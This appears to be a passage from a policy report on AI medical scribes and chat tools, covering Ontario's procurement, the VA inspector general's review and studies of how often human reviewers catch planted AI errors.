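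Review also doesn't change how much better one product is than another. If doctors catch the same share of errors from each, a product that makes half as many errors leaves half as many in the record. Suppose that 5,000 doctors each write 80 notes a week with a scribe that makes one serious error in 5% of them, close to the rate that physicians in California reported. The drafts would contain 20,000 serious errors a week. If doctors caught 90% of them, 2,000 would reach the record, and a scribe that made half as many serious errors would leave 1,000.

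The minister and Falk are partly right, because a more accurate scribe would prevent 10,000 errors a week if nobody checked the notes and only 1,000 if doctors caught 90%. Accuracy at purchase would stop mattering for safety only if doctors caught every error. Even then, correcting a less accurate scribe's extra errors would take time, and saving time was the main reason to buy a scribe. A more accurate scribe may also make doctors less careful, which would reduce the gain.

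The most common fault in Ontario's test was leaving out details, which doctors find hard to catch. The evaluators could compare each note with a recording, which a doctor working from memory cannot do. For many products, the test may be the only time anyone independent of the vendor makes that comparison.

### Weights and minimum scores

Spence recommended that Supply Ontario give more weight to accuracy, security, privacy and bias in future purchases of AI, and set minimum scores for each. The agency accepted the minimum scores but rejected the change in weighting, saying that the mandatory and scored criteria together gave these subjects enough weight.

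For a list like this one, minimum scores are a more effective remedy than heavier weights, because they exclude a product with poor notes however many points it earns on other criteria, including those for its head office. Heavier weights matter most when a buyer picks a single winner, but Supply Ontario approved multiple vendors and left the choice to doctors. If accuracy had been worth 40 points instead of 20 and the pass mark had stayed at 70%, a bid would have needed 385 points out of 550. The average approved vendor had 393 points from the other criteria, so it would still have passed with a zero for accuracy.

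But Supply Ontario says in its reply that the minimum scores will ensure an emphasis on "security and privacy controls", and doesn't mention accuracy. A minimum for accuracy would also require a better test, because with two recordings, one misheard drug name could decide whether a vendor passes.

### A button to confirm the review

The Ontario Medical Association tells doctors to review and edit a scribe's output every time, and OntarioMD has issued guidelines on manual review. But vendors did not have to build in a step where doctors confirm that they have reviewed the note, so Spence recommended that Supply Ontario require one.

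Supply Ontario agreed, but promised only to work with vendors on the "feasibility" of mandatory confirmation in future procurements, and made no such promise about the products already on the list. Requiring confirmation can't be very difficult technically, since police officers who use Draft One already have to sign a statement before they file a report. If confirming a note took five seconds, a doctor with 80 notes a week would spend less than seven minutes on it, out of the five hours that the minister says a scribe saves.

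The benefit may also be small, because doctors who now sign notes without reading them could confirm them without reading them. The confirmation would then make an unread note look more trustworthy to a later reader and make it easier for the vendor to blame the doctor. Software could collect better evidence of review by recording how long the note was open and how much of it the doctor changed. It could also ask the doctor to confirm the drug and dose separately, since 12 of the 20 products got a drug wrong.

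One of Ontario's privacy rules makes it harder to find out how well doctors' review catches errors. According to the tender page, a scribe should destroy its notes once the doctor has reviewed the text and uploaded it to the patient's record. This limits what a hacker could steal from a vendor, but it also removes the model's draft, so clinics can't trace errors. Police departments had the same problem until Axon let them keep Draft One's first drafts. A clinic could avoid this problem by storing the draft in its own records system, which already holds the patient's other information.

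### What Ontario has done since

Supply Ontario reopened the list in January 2026, after Spence's team had finished its fieldwork but before she published. Only new vendors could apply (Supply Ontario, 2026), so the existing products did not have to compete again. By June the list had grown from 18 products to at least 25, according to the vendor profiles in Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123*. The new vendors included Heidi, a foreign company, so foreign companies could now qualify, but this doesn't show whether the agency had changed the weights.

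The agency says that all current scribe contracts now require an independent security report every year. It has promised to require bias test results in future AI purchases, but will only "consider" live demonstrations. In Supply Ontario's *Vendor Feature Matrix Tender 20123 V2* (2026), a comparison chart for buyers dated 25 June, every vendor has a tick for regular assessments of security threats and privacy risks. Five of the original 20 vendors had not submitted these assessments when they bid. The ticks are useful to doctors only if someone at the agency has read the assessments.

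Ontario's privacy commissioner has published guidance on AI scribes, and Supply Ontario has promised to review that guidance. The guidance applies principles that the commissioner wrote with the province's human rights commission. In light of those principles, Legal 500's *Part 2* (2026), an article for health care providers, advises buyers to consider whether they can get a product's error rates and the methods behind them before they sign.

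Two family doctors who use scribes, Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, think Supply Ontario's reliance on vendors' claims matters more than the hallucinations. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, they point out that the agency will next lead the purchase of a single medical records system for primary care across the province. They want independent checks in place before that purchase begins. The auditor general's office normally follows up on its recommendations after two years. That would be May 2028, after the current scribe arrangement expires on 27 April 2028, unless Supply Ontario extends it.

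## How the US Department of Veterans Affairs gave one task two risk labels

Doctors at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) can use AI to draft clinic notes in two ways. Some are piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to the visit and writes the note. Others paste a transcript or other clinical information into a general-purpose chat tool and ask it for a note. VA classed the scribe as high-impact AI, a federal label that requires testing, monitoring and human oversight. It did not give the chat tools that label, so they went into use without those safeguards.

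The department's watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), criticised this difference on 11 June 2026 in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*. Ontario had tested its scribes on only two recordings, but VA had no central check on the notes its chat tools wrote.

### What staff asked the chat tools to do

VA approved both Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat and its in-house chat tool, VA GPT, for work with patient information. It had signed up more than 95,000 users for VA GPT by early 2026 and said the tool helps with administrative tasks, according to MeriTalk's *VA Reports 367 AI Use Cases in 2025 as Deployments Expand*.

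The inspectors could not find out how often staff used the tools for patient care, because VA had no way to measure it. The best evidence came from an app where staff shared their prompts, the written instructions they give a chat tool.

| Purpose of the prompt | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting clinical notes | 56 | 41% |
| Summarising patient care | 17 | 13% |
| Other clinical purposes | 6 | 4% |
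| Not clinical | 56 | 41% |

The 79 clinical prompts out of 135 show that staff used the tools for much more than administration. They don't mean that 59% of all chats concerned patients, because the figures count prompts rather than uses. One prompt may produce thousands of notes and another none, and people who share prompts are probably keener on AI than their colleagues.

Some news reports put the number of staff using the tools at more than 15,000. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026), a blog post, points out that the inspectors never gave that figure. The number probably comes from adding the active users of two online discussion sites (10,997 and 4,835). Some people may have used both sites, and joining a discussion about AI doesn't mean using it on a patient's record.

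VA knew that doctors were using the tools in this way. Its AI teams gave presentations on generative AI in health care, published tips on writing prompts and drafted instructions for writing clinical notes with VA GPT. VA's doctors were doing what their employer had taught them to do, unlike the police staff in Birmingham who had used Copilot without approval.

### The federal test and its safeguards

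The high-impact label comes from the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies. AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The definition expressly includes effects on human health, and it can apply even if a person oversees the decision. AI used in medical work can fall outside the definition if nobody relies mainly on its output.

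The same chat tool can fall on either side of this line. The examples below are illustrative.

| Use | Is the output a principal basis for a significant decision? |
|---|---|
| Rewording an email about the staff rota | No |
| Drafting a note that the doctor checks after the visit | Perhaps not for that visit, but possibly for the next doctor who treats the patient |
| Summarising a long record before a first appointment | Probably, if the doctor reads only the summary |
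| Suggesting a diagnosis | Yes, if the doctor relies on it |

The visit note is the hardest case. A doctor usually chooses the treatment before the note is written, so on a narrow reading neither the scribe nor the chat tool would qualify. Both would qualify on a wider reading, because the next doctor may prescribe based on the note. VA evidently took the wider reading for its scribe, and it would need a reason to take the narrower one when a chatbot writes the same note.

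The label triggers seven safeguards. The right-hand column of the table suggests what each could mean for drafting notes.

| Safeguard | Possible application |
|---|---|
| Testing before launch | Try common prompts on sample visits and count the errors |
| Impact assessment | Record the benefits, costs and risks, have an independent colleague review them, and have a named official sign for the risk |
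| Ongoing monitoring | Recheck a sample of notes regularly, especially after a model update |
| Training | Teach doctors which errors this tool tends to make |
| Human oversight | Decide who can intervene or switch the tool off |
| Remedies and appeals | Let a patient ask a person to review a decision based on the note |
| Feedback | Give doctors and patients a way to report problems |

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these safeguards in place for each high-impact use or stop using the AI for it. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard but must justify the waiver in writing. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. VA's scribe was still a pilot and might have qualified for the exemption, but VA applied the safeguards anyway. The chat tools were open to all staff and had none of the safeguards.

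### Labelling the product or the use

Suppose a doctor uses VA GPT in one morning to reword an email, draft a visit note and summarise a 400-page record. If VA has to give the whole product one label, it can either leave the note and the summary without safeguards or require an impact assessment that also covers emails. Most managers would understandably leave the product unlabelled. If VA labels each use instead, the safeguards apply to the note and the summary but not to the email.

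The rules in M-25-21 apply to particular uses of AI. Under its definitions, a significant change in an AI tool's purpose or context counts as a modification of the tool, even if the software stays the same. Agencies must also list their AI by "use case". But VA lists VA GPT as a single use case, a chat interface for administrative tasks, and this description leaves out its use for clinical notes.

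A risk label on one product can also push work towards another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that VA doctors draft 10,000 notes a week with AI, and that serious errors appear in 2.5% of notes from the scribe, which has safeguards, and 5% of notes from chat tools without them. If doctors draft 8,000 notes with the scribe and 2,000 with the chat tools, 300 notes will contain a serious error. If paperwork delays the scribe and doctors draft half of its notes with the chat tools instead, that number will rise to 400. Doctors have an incentive to switch wherever the unlabelled tool is easier to get.

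Labelling by use requires someone to find out what the uses are. VA leaders told the inspectors that they had put rapid access to the chat tools ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. They had a point, since nobody can test every prompt a doctor might type, but VA could test the common ones. Asgari and colleagues, whose error rates the inspectors cite, showed how much a prompt's wording can matter, so VA's 56 note-writing prompts may differ widely in quality. Running each prompt on 20 recorded visits would produce 1,120 notes. Checking them with software would cost about $1,050 at the price Fox and colleagues paid, and clinicians would also need to verify a sample.

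A model may also respond differently to the same prompt each time, so one good note proves little. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, suggest running the same task many times, sorting the responses into types and measuring how the mix shifts when the prompt changes. One of their measures is half the sum of the absolute changes in each type's share. If 90% of notes mention an allergy under one prompt and 70% do under a reworded version, the measure is (0.2 + 0.2)/2, or 0.2. The authors, who work in risk management at a bank and an insurer, tried this on sorting borrowers and recommending music, not on medical notes. They also warn that a result holds only for the model, prompt and settings tested, so VA would have to repeat its tests after every update.

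### Search engines and unnecessary bureaucracy

VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed that users are responsible for how they use them. A regional VA health system said something similar in WMAR-2 News' *As VA expands AI in health care, OIG raises concerns*: clinicians "only use AI as a support tool" and staff always make the decisions. The search engine comparison is somewhat persuasive, because if a doctor finds a wrong dose on a website and prescribes it, people blame the doctor and don't expect the hospital to have tested the search engine first.

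Delay would also have had drawbacks. In a VA survey, users reported that VA GPT saved them two to three hours a week on average. If that were true of all 95,000 users, they would save at least 190,000 hours a week. That estimate may be too high, because people who like the tool are probably more likely to use it often and answer surveys about it. Doctors without an approved chat tool might also paste patient information into a consumer one.

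The inspectors called the comparison flawed. A search engine finds links to existing pages, but a chat tool combines and transforms its sources into new text, such as a visit note. The doctor no longer has to write the note, as they would after using a search engine, but has to notice any errors in it.

The chat tools were poor search engines because neither could search the web at the time of the review, which left their knowledge out of date. VA has since switched on web search in Copilot Chat. Military Times' *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (2026) reports that VA gave the high-impact label to the public chatbot on VA.gov, which helps veterans find information and services. That chatbot resembles a search engine more closely than the chat tools do. VA applied the label to 215 of the 367 uses in its inventory, so it was not generally reluctant to use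 it.

The leaders also argued in their defence that they were following instructions. M-25-21 directs agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements that inhibit innovation", and one VA leader summed up the guidance as pushing risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level". The inspectors agreed that this view was consistent with the memorandum. But the memorandum also makes the seven safeguards compulsory for high-impact AI, so an agency can't treat them as unnecessary once a use qualifies as high-impact.

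M-25-21 tells agencies to let "trained and accountable agency officials at the lowest appropriate level" assess and accept risks. This does not leave those decisions to whoever is using the model. A doctor is accountable for the patient and may well notice a bad note, but can't see that the same prompt is failing in 30 other clinics.

The Federation of American Scientists warns that the federal rules could protect people better at some agencies than at others. Within VA, two patients in the same hospital could have had different protection because their doctors used different software.

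### Why no reports does not mean no harm

VA staff report medical errors and near misses through the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which VA shares with the Defense Department. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for mentions of AI and found none.

An error by a chat tool will appear in such a search only if someone notices the harm, reports it, realises that AI was involved and writes that down. As with AI scribes, harm from an omission in a note can look like a prescribing error, and staff will probably report it as one. The system had no category for AI, and the person filing the report could not tell that a chatbot had drafted the note, because VA cannot identify AI-written records. The AI lead at VA's National Center for Patient Safety told the inspectors that a safety manager might classify an incident by its outcome and never identify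 AI's role.

Some invented figures show how little the absence of reports proves. Suppose that AI-drafted notes cause 600 harmful errors a year, that staff report 10% of them, that they realise AI was involved in 5% of those cases, and that they mention it in 20% of those. The expected number of reports that mention AI is then

600 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.6

If reports arrive independently, the chance of seeing none in a year is e^(−0.6), or about 55%. With no harmful errors, the chance is 100%. Someone who initially thought 600 errors and no errors were equally likely should therefore raise their probability of no errors from 50% to only about 65%.

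It is also a little suspicious that none of the 180,000 reports mention AI. The tools were open to all staff, so one might expect at least a few minor complaints about slow responses or silly output. Staff most likely did not think of this system as the place to record problems with AI. Similarly, the Home Office's inbox for faulty asylum summaries received far fewer reports than the specialists' checks would suggest.

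In a January memo, before the full report, the Inspector General warned that VA's health service had no formal way to "identify, track, or resolve" risks from generative AI, according to MeriTalk's *VHA’s AI Use Poses Potential Patient Safety Risk, OIG Says*. The patient safety centre had noticed the gap too, and in 2025 it asked the Defense Health Agency, its partner in running the system, to add AI to the list of causes. No formal decision followed. The centre had met VA's Digital Health Office about AI only once.

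Adding AI to the list will help when the person reporting knows that AI was involved. For other cases, VA would have to mark AI-drafted notes when doctors create them. It could then compare a sample of marked notes with unmarked ones and find errors before they hurt anyone. Marking notes is harder with a chat tool than with a scribe, because the doctor copies text from one program into another without a record of where it came from. VA could add a box for the doctor to tick or, if it keeps the chats, search them for passages that also appear in patients' notes. Once AI is on the list, the number of reports that mention it will probably rise. That would be a sign of better reporting, not evidence that the tools had become more dangerous.

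VA also needs to know how many notes the chat tools write, because twenty reported errors would be alarming among 1,000 notes but reassuring among ten million.

### The inspectors' own use of Copilot

The inspectors disclose in an appendix that they used Copilot Chat, one of the tools they were investigating, to go through interview transcripts, documents, questionnaire answers and observations. They then checked the output against the sources and edited the report. They judged that this use was not high-impact, because their teams do not use AI as "the principal basis" for decisions or actions.

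The test in M-25-21 is broader, since it covers AI that serves as *a* principal basis. If an inspector relied heavily on both a Copilot summary and a site visit, each would be a principal basis for the finding.

Their conclusion still seems right for this report. The decision was what to recommend, and the recommendations were not binding. VA saw a draft and could object to mistakes before publication. Several of the main findings, such as the missing label and the reporting-system search that found nothing, are also easy to confirm without interview summaries.

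The reason they gave is weaker, because VA's doctors also check the output and make the decisions themselves. Under M-25-21, human oversight doesn't settle whether a use is high-impact. People checking Copilot's output against the sources could also easily miss an omission, such as a nurse's complaint on page 40 of a transcript.

That would matter more in another of the office's uses. *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026) reports that inspectors have used Copilot Chat on the evidence for audits of VA health facilities. A missed complaint there could leave a hazard uncorrected in a hospital. Whether that use is high-impact depends largely on whether inspectors also read the transcripts in full.

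The inspectors took more care than VA required of its doctors. They used standardised prompts that colleagues had reviewed and evaluated, and they told readers they had used AI. But they don't give the results of the evaluation, so readers can't tell how often Copilot missed something.

### What VA agreed to do

The inspectors made three recommendations to the Under Secretary for Health, who ran VA's health service:

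1. Review how staff use the chat tools, define which clinical uses are allowed and who oversees them, and plan how to reduce the risks.
2. Evaluate whether safeguards for high-impact tools such as the scribe should be adapted for chat tools in clinical work.
3. Build the monitoring of AI risks into existing patient safety programmes, and train staff to recognise and report problems.

The health service accepted the first "in principle" and the other two outright. It set April 2027 as the target for all three, a year after the federal deadline for safeguards on high-impact AI.

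The department promised guidance for "specified applications" of generative AI, which amounts to sorting by use, but did not promise to label the chat tools high-impact. It said that clinical uses would get testing, impact assessments, monitoring and training, which are four of the seven safeguards. Its response doesn't mention appeals for patients or feedback from the public, and covers human oversight only by promising to define staff responsibilities.

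The new guidance will also include penalties for inappropriate use of the tools, which could undermine the third recommendation. A doctor who may have broken the rules by using a chatbot has a good reason not to mention it in an incident report, and may be the only person who knows. The Joint Commission, which accredits VA's hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommend voluntary, blinded reporting of safety events that involve AI. VA could combine penalties with this kind of reporting if it protected people who report their own mistakes.

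Some changes came sooner. After the January memo, VA gave the patient safety centre a seat on the subcommittee that assesses AI, and the centre began working with the Defense Health Agency to add an AI category to the reporting system. The centre has also supplied safety information for new AI tools.

The official who signed the response resigned effective 6 July, and VA's chief technology and AI officer had announced his departure in March, according to Bureaucracy Times. The plan could still go ahead without them, since a standing workgroup is responsible for most of the work. But the workgroup was formed only in January 2026, and VA is also reorganising the management of its health service. The inspectors say they will check whether the changes work and last.

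### How British and banking regulators draw the line

In Britain, whether a scribe counts as a medical device depends on what its maker says it is for. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published on 29 July by the medical devices regulator, MHRA, gives the example of a scribe that only summarises a consultation for a clinician to check, which is not a medical device. An identical scribe is a device if its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", even if there is a general disclaimer elsewhere. NHS England brought Version 3 of its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* into line with this on the same day, according to Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS*. Under this rule, VA's scribe and chat tools would probably be classified the same way for summarising a visit, with neither counted as a medical device. The maker's purpose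 also matters more than the doctor's, so a doctor who misuses a summary to make a diagnosis does not turn the software into a device. Hospitals still have NHS England's advice on using such products safely, and the health safety investigator HSSIB has opened an investigation, according to Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026).

American bank regulators pay more attention to what the user does. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which on 17 April replaced guidance from 2011, ties a model's risk to its purpose and to how much of the bank's business depends on it, as well as to its complexity. It warns that even an accurate model is risky if a bank misuses it, and advises further analysis before a bank extends a model to a new use. This would have been good advice for VA when its doctors began writing notes with an administrative chat tool. But a footnote excludes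 generative AI as too new and fast-changing, although the regulators still expect a bank's own risk management to guide its controls on such tools. The guidance is also not enforceable. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes it for leaving bankers to sort out many of the concerns about AI themselves. The regulators plan to request information on generative AI but had not yet done so in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

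## What human review catches, and how it can be tested

VA, Supply Ontario and the Home Office all relied on a person to check the draft, and none has published a count of the errors that person finds. Nobody can get that count from finished documents, because an error the reviewer missed looks just like correct text. Researchers therefore plant known errors in drafts and count how many of them reviewers catch.

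### How many planted errors reviewers find

Biro, who also ran the test of two AI scribes described earlier, tried this in 2025 with colleagues and 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each physician handled 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the physician could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission.

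In a test of 20 physicians, each missed on average two thirds of the four faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. At least 13 physicians missed each faulty draft, and only one dealt with the errors in all four. In a survey, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

The detection rate might have been different with four other errors. But most of the physicians missed each of the four used, so a single obscure error can't explain the result. In the simple model of review described earlier, lowering the detection rate from 60% to one third cuts the value of checking the benefit-claim note from $120 to about $67.

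Other researchers have run similar tests on office work and medical images. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people in the United States check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each screen showed a table from a report, the rules for reading it, and a figure "according to the AI". The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and modelled the wrong ones on mistakes language models had made in the same task. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested mammogram ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people oversaw an AI agent through a series of tasks, some of which contained a silent defect, an error that causes no visible failure.

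| Reviewers | Errors | Share caught | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 primary care physicians | 4 of 18 draft replies | 33% | PcMED Project |
| 2,784 people recruited online | 4 of the 7 figures that counted | 82% of wrong digits, 77% of figures from the wrong cell, 31% of figures that broke a rule | Beck and colleagues |
| 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 suggested ratings | 20% for inexperienced, 25% for moderately experienced and 46% for very experienced readers | *Augmentation or erosion?* |
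| People overseeing an AI agent | Silent defects | 50% right after a visible failure, 9% one task later | *Looks Fine to Me* |

For the radiologists, "caught" means giving the right rating despite a wrong suggestion. That is harder than spotting a wrong date, so the rows can't be used to rank the professions.

The differences in detection rates within Beck's experiment are more informative, because the same people checked every kind of error. They caught 82% of wrong digits, which they could see by comparing two numbers, but only 31% of errors that required applying a rule. A doctor may likewise correct a misspelt drug name but approve a note that records a suspicion from the visit as a diagnosis. A single detection rate for a clinic would hide this difference.

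Participants spent about 55 seconds on each table, and no longer on the wrong figures than on the right ones. They spent as long on the tables they misjudged as on those they judged correctly. The missed errors therefore don't seem to come from people clicking through without reading.

### Why reviewers miss errors

The mammogram experiment gives the clearest evidence of automation bias. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Part of that gap exists because correct suggestions help. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes another simulated study, of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy to well below what people achieved without AI.

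About half of Beck's participants had answered questions on their attitudes to AI, most of them a week earlier. Among these, sceptics caught more errors than people who liked AI, but also rejected more correct figures. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10%, on top of the £1.95 paid for the task, made no meaningful difference. A larger bonus might have worked, but the result fits the idea that people were already trying.

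Reviewers may also lose vigilance when errors are rare. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The paper treats this as suggestive, and the numbers are small. Participants often remained highly confident after missing a defect, even when they had seen the previous round's outcome.

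Errors are rarer at work than in experiments, which is a reason to expect reviewers to do worse there. The planted errors affected 22% of Biro's drafts, 30% of the radiologists' later suggestions and 57% of Beck's scored figures. At Davis, physicians found a serious error in about 5% of the drafts they rated, so a doctor there might read 20 notes between serious errors. None of these experiments ran long enough to measure fatigue over weeks of mostly correct drafts.

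Fluent text is a popular explanation for why reviewers miss errors, but it has less evidence behind it. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Indirect support comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), in which people relied less on wrong answers when the accompanying explanation contradicted itself, a warning sign that is less common in polished drafts.

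Lack of access to the source probably matters more. Users defer to a machine more as its output gets harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Beck's participants had the table in front of them when they caught 77% of the figures taken from the wrong cell, whereas doctors who check notes from memory have no source to consult.

Biro's physicians caught omissions about as often as false statements, according to Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, although omissions ought to be harder to catch. Four faulty drafts are too few to settle the question, and a reply to one short message is easier to check for gaps than a note on a whole visit. For software, as described earlier, omissions are much harder to catch than false statements.

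### When review works

In a randomised trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists using a medical language model called AMIE reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. The researchers found that the cardiologists identified most hallucinations, and that cardiologist and model together made fewer errors overall. When the cardiologists asked AMIE about a hallucination, it corrected itself. But the 6.5% figure comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it excludes any hallucinations they missed.

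Expertise also seems to help in radiology. Very experienced radiologists resisted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as inexperienced ones. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, those at the higher of two training levels had about one-eleventh the odds of automation bias, though the researchers want larger studies to confirm this. But expertise did not protect Biro's physicians, even though they were answering the kind of message they answer every week.

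An important difference is that the cardiologists were working through a difficult case and wanted the right answer, while the physicians were clearing an inbox and had a finished reply they could send unchanged. Reviewers also do better when they have to answer a specific question, such as whether 533 is the right figure for 2020, than when they only have to approve a page.

### Whether checking uses up the time saved

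Ohde and others argue that checking can consume the time a model saves. Replies to patients are a good test of this because they are short and doctors can write them quickly. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) compared AI-generated replies with real ones and analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors.

They concluded that a doctor may spend longer editing such a reply than writing one. A comparison of texts can only suggest how long editing takes, but other evidence supports this conclusion. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In live pilots, clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts and measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

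Ohde's argument is strongest where a proper check means going back to the source. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor takes six minutes to write a note, one minute to skim a draft, and ten minutes to check a draft against the recording. Compared with writing the note, skimming a draft saves five minutes, while fully checking it adds four. If doctors fully check every note, the tool loses time. If they fully check fewer than five notes in nine and skim the rest, it still saves time. Ohde's argument therefore doesn't rule out thorough checks, but a clinic that wants to save time has to choose which notes get them.

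A time saving that appears without any such choice should worry the buyer, because it may consist largely of checks that nobody made.

### What a signature settles

A signature establishes who is responsible for an error, but official guidance tends to leave open whether anyone looked for the error or could have found it. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) analysed 74 official documents that bear on AI scribes, 13 of which deal with scribes directly. The direct guidance treats the generated note as provisional until a clinician has reviewed it, and makes that review the central safeguard. It rarely specifies how to review a note, how much time to allow or what counts as evidence of a review.

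A hospital that follows only the official guidance will know who is to blame for a bad note but have little idea how to prevent one. Ontario's privacy commissioner is an exception, and wants software to flag notes that nobody has reviewed and block their disclosure until someone has. Atiku coded the documents alone and excluded advice from membership bodies such as the British Medical Association. That advice may be more practical.

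Clinicians are professionally liable for the notes they sign, according to Healthcare Dive. But no malpractice case about an AI scribe has become public, so courts have not yet ruled on how carefully a doctor must check the notes.

Lawyers have more explicit rules. They are expected to understand what generative AI can and can't do before using it for clients, according to an American Bar Association opinion and guidance from Texas, California, Michigan and North Carolina cited in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026). The paper also argues that false output is a foreseeable engineering risk rather than a random glitch, so being surprised by it is a poor excuse.

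The same reasoning could apply to the hospital as well as the person who signs. A doctor sued over a missed error might cite Biro's experiment, in which most of the physicians missed every planted error, because a court may hesitate to call typical performance careless. The patient's lawyer could then ask why the hospital had relied on a check that usually fails. How courts would respond is unknown, but a hospital that had measured its own detection rate could at least answer the lawyer's question.

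### Planting errors to measure detection

An organisation can run its own version of these experiments. It takes drafts whose sources it holds, inserts errors, mixes the drafts into the normal workload, and counts how many of the errors reviewers correct. Before any of these documents goes on file, the organisation must also remove every planted error that the reviewer missed.

If reviewers find 30 of 50 planted errors, the detection rate is 60%. Because 50 is a small number, the true rate could be quite different. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives the plausible range. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of planted errors and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

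(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 46% to 72%. This rules out a claim that review catches 90% of errors, but it is too imprecise to distinguish a reviewer who misses half from one who misses a third. Narrowing the range to five points either way takes about 370 planted errors.

Even this range is too narrow if a few people reviewed all the drafts, because reviewers differ. Taylor et al. (2026) found that some physicians at Davis changed an average of 1.9% of the words in their drafts, and others up to 69.3%. If five doctors review ten errors each, and the correlation between results from the same doctor is 0.2, the 50 results are worth only about 18 independent ones, and the range widens to 38–79%. Adding doctors narrows the range more than giving each doctor more errors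 to review.

Measuring how much reviewers edit is a poor substitute for planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them. The Davis physicians left some drafts unchanged, but they also had no concerns about most of the drafts they rated. A doctor may leave a note alone because it is correct, or rewrite half of it for style and still miss a wrong dose.

Planting a good error takes care. Fox and colleagues tried to remove a fact completely from clinical notes 126 times, and only 71 of the results passed their checks. Often the fact survived elsewhere in the note, since almost a third of the facts in their notes appeared more than once. Grading the errors is also hard. When two models graded the importance of the same details without written criteria, they agreed barely more than chance (0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). In a separate comparison with a written rubric, agreement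 was 0.66. An organisation that wants a detection rate for major errors should therefore write down what counts as major before the test starts.

The test also needs correct drafts, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error. Beck and colleagues included correct figures for this reason. One of these figures looked wrong to anyone who did not know a technical rule about emissions, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

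Planting an error in every second draft makes the test quick, but reviewers will soon be on the alert. If only one draft in 20 contains an error, the organisation needs 1,000 drafts to plant 50 errors. Twenty doctors who each write 80 notes a week would write that many in less than a week.

### How many finished documents to sample

Planting errors in documents tests how well a reviewer catches them. To learn how many real errors get past review, an organisation has to compare a random sample of signed documents with their sources.

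A clean sample is weaker evidence than it looks. If a share p of all documents contains a major error, the chance that n random documents contain none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a shortcut called the rule of three:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

If 300 sampled documents contain no major error, the true rate may still be about 1%. If they contain one, the highest plausible rate rises to about 1.6%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 documents with no major error. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes 500 hours, compared with 50 hours for the smaller sample.

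The rule also works for small checks. In the August 2026 census, an outside clinician upheld all 12 errors that Fox and colleagues asked about, but the 95% interval for the share upheld still starts at 76%.

These figures assume that auditors notice every major error in the sample, but auditors, like other reviewers, can miss some. If they catch only 60%, the highest plausible rate after 300 clean documents is 3 ÷ (300 × 0.6), or about 1.7%, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes 5,000 clean documents. Readers of an audit report therefore need the auditors' detection rate as well as the sample size.

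### Links to the source and marks of uncertainty

Linking each sentence to its source makes checking faster, but reviewers can still miss many errors. In *HoT* (2025), a model highlighted the facts in a question that its answer relied on. Users spent about 47 seconds on each answer, nearly 25% less than without highlights. They correctly judged 84% of the right answers but only 55% of the wrong ones, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The highlights may mostly be making users more confident.

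A link can also be false. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers put errors into a table of facts taken from ten documents and asked a model to check it. The model approved most of the wrong entries and sometimes cited page numbers as support. It is safer to have ordinary software fetch the passage and show it beside the sentence for the reviewer to read. Neither kind of link shows the reviewer what has been left out.

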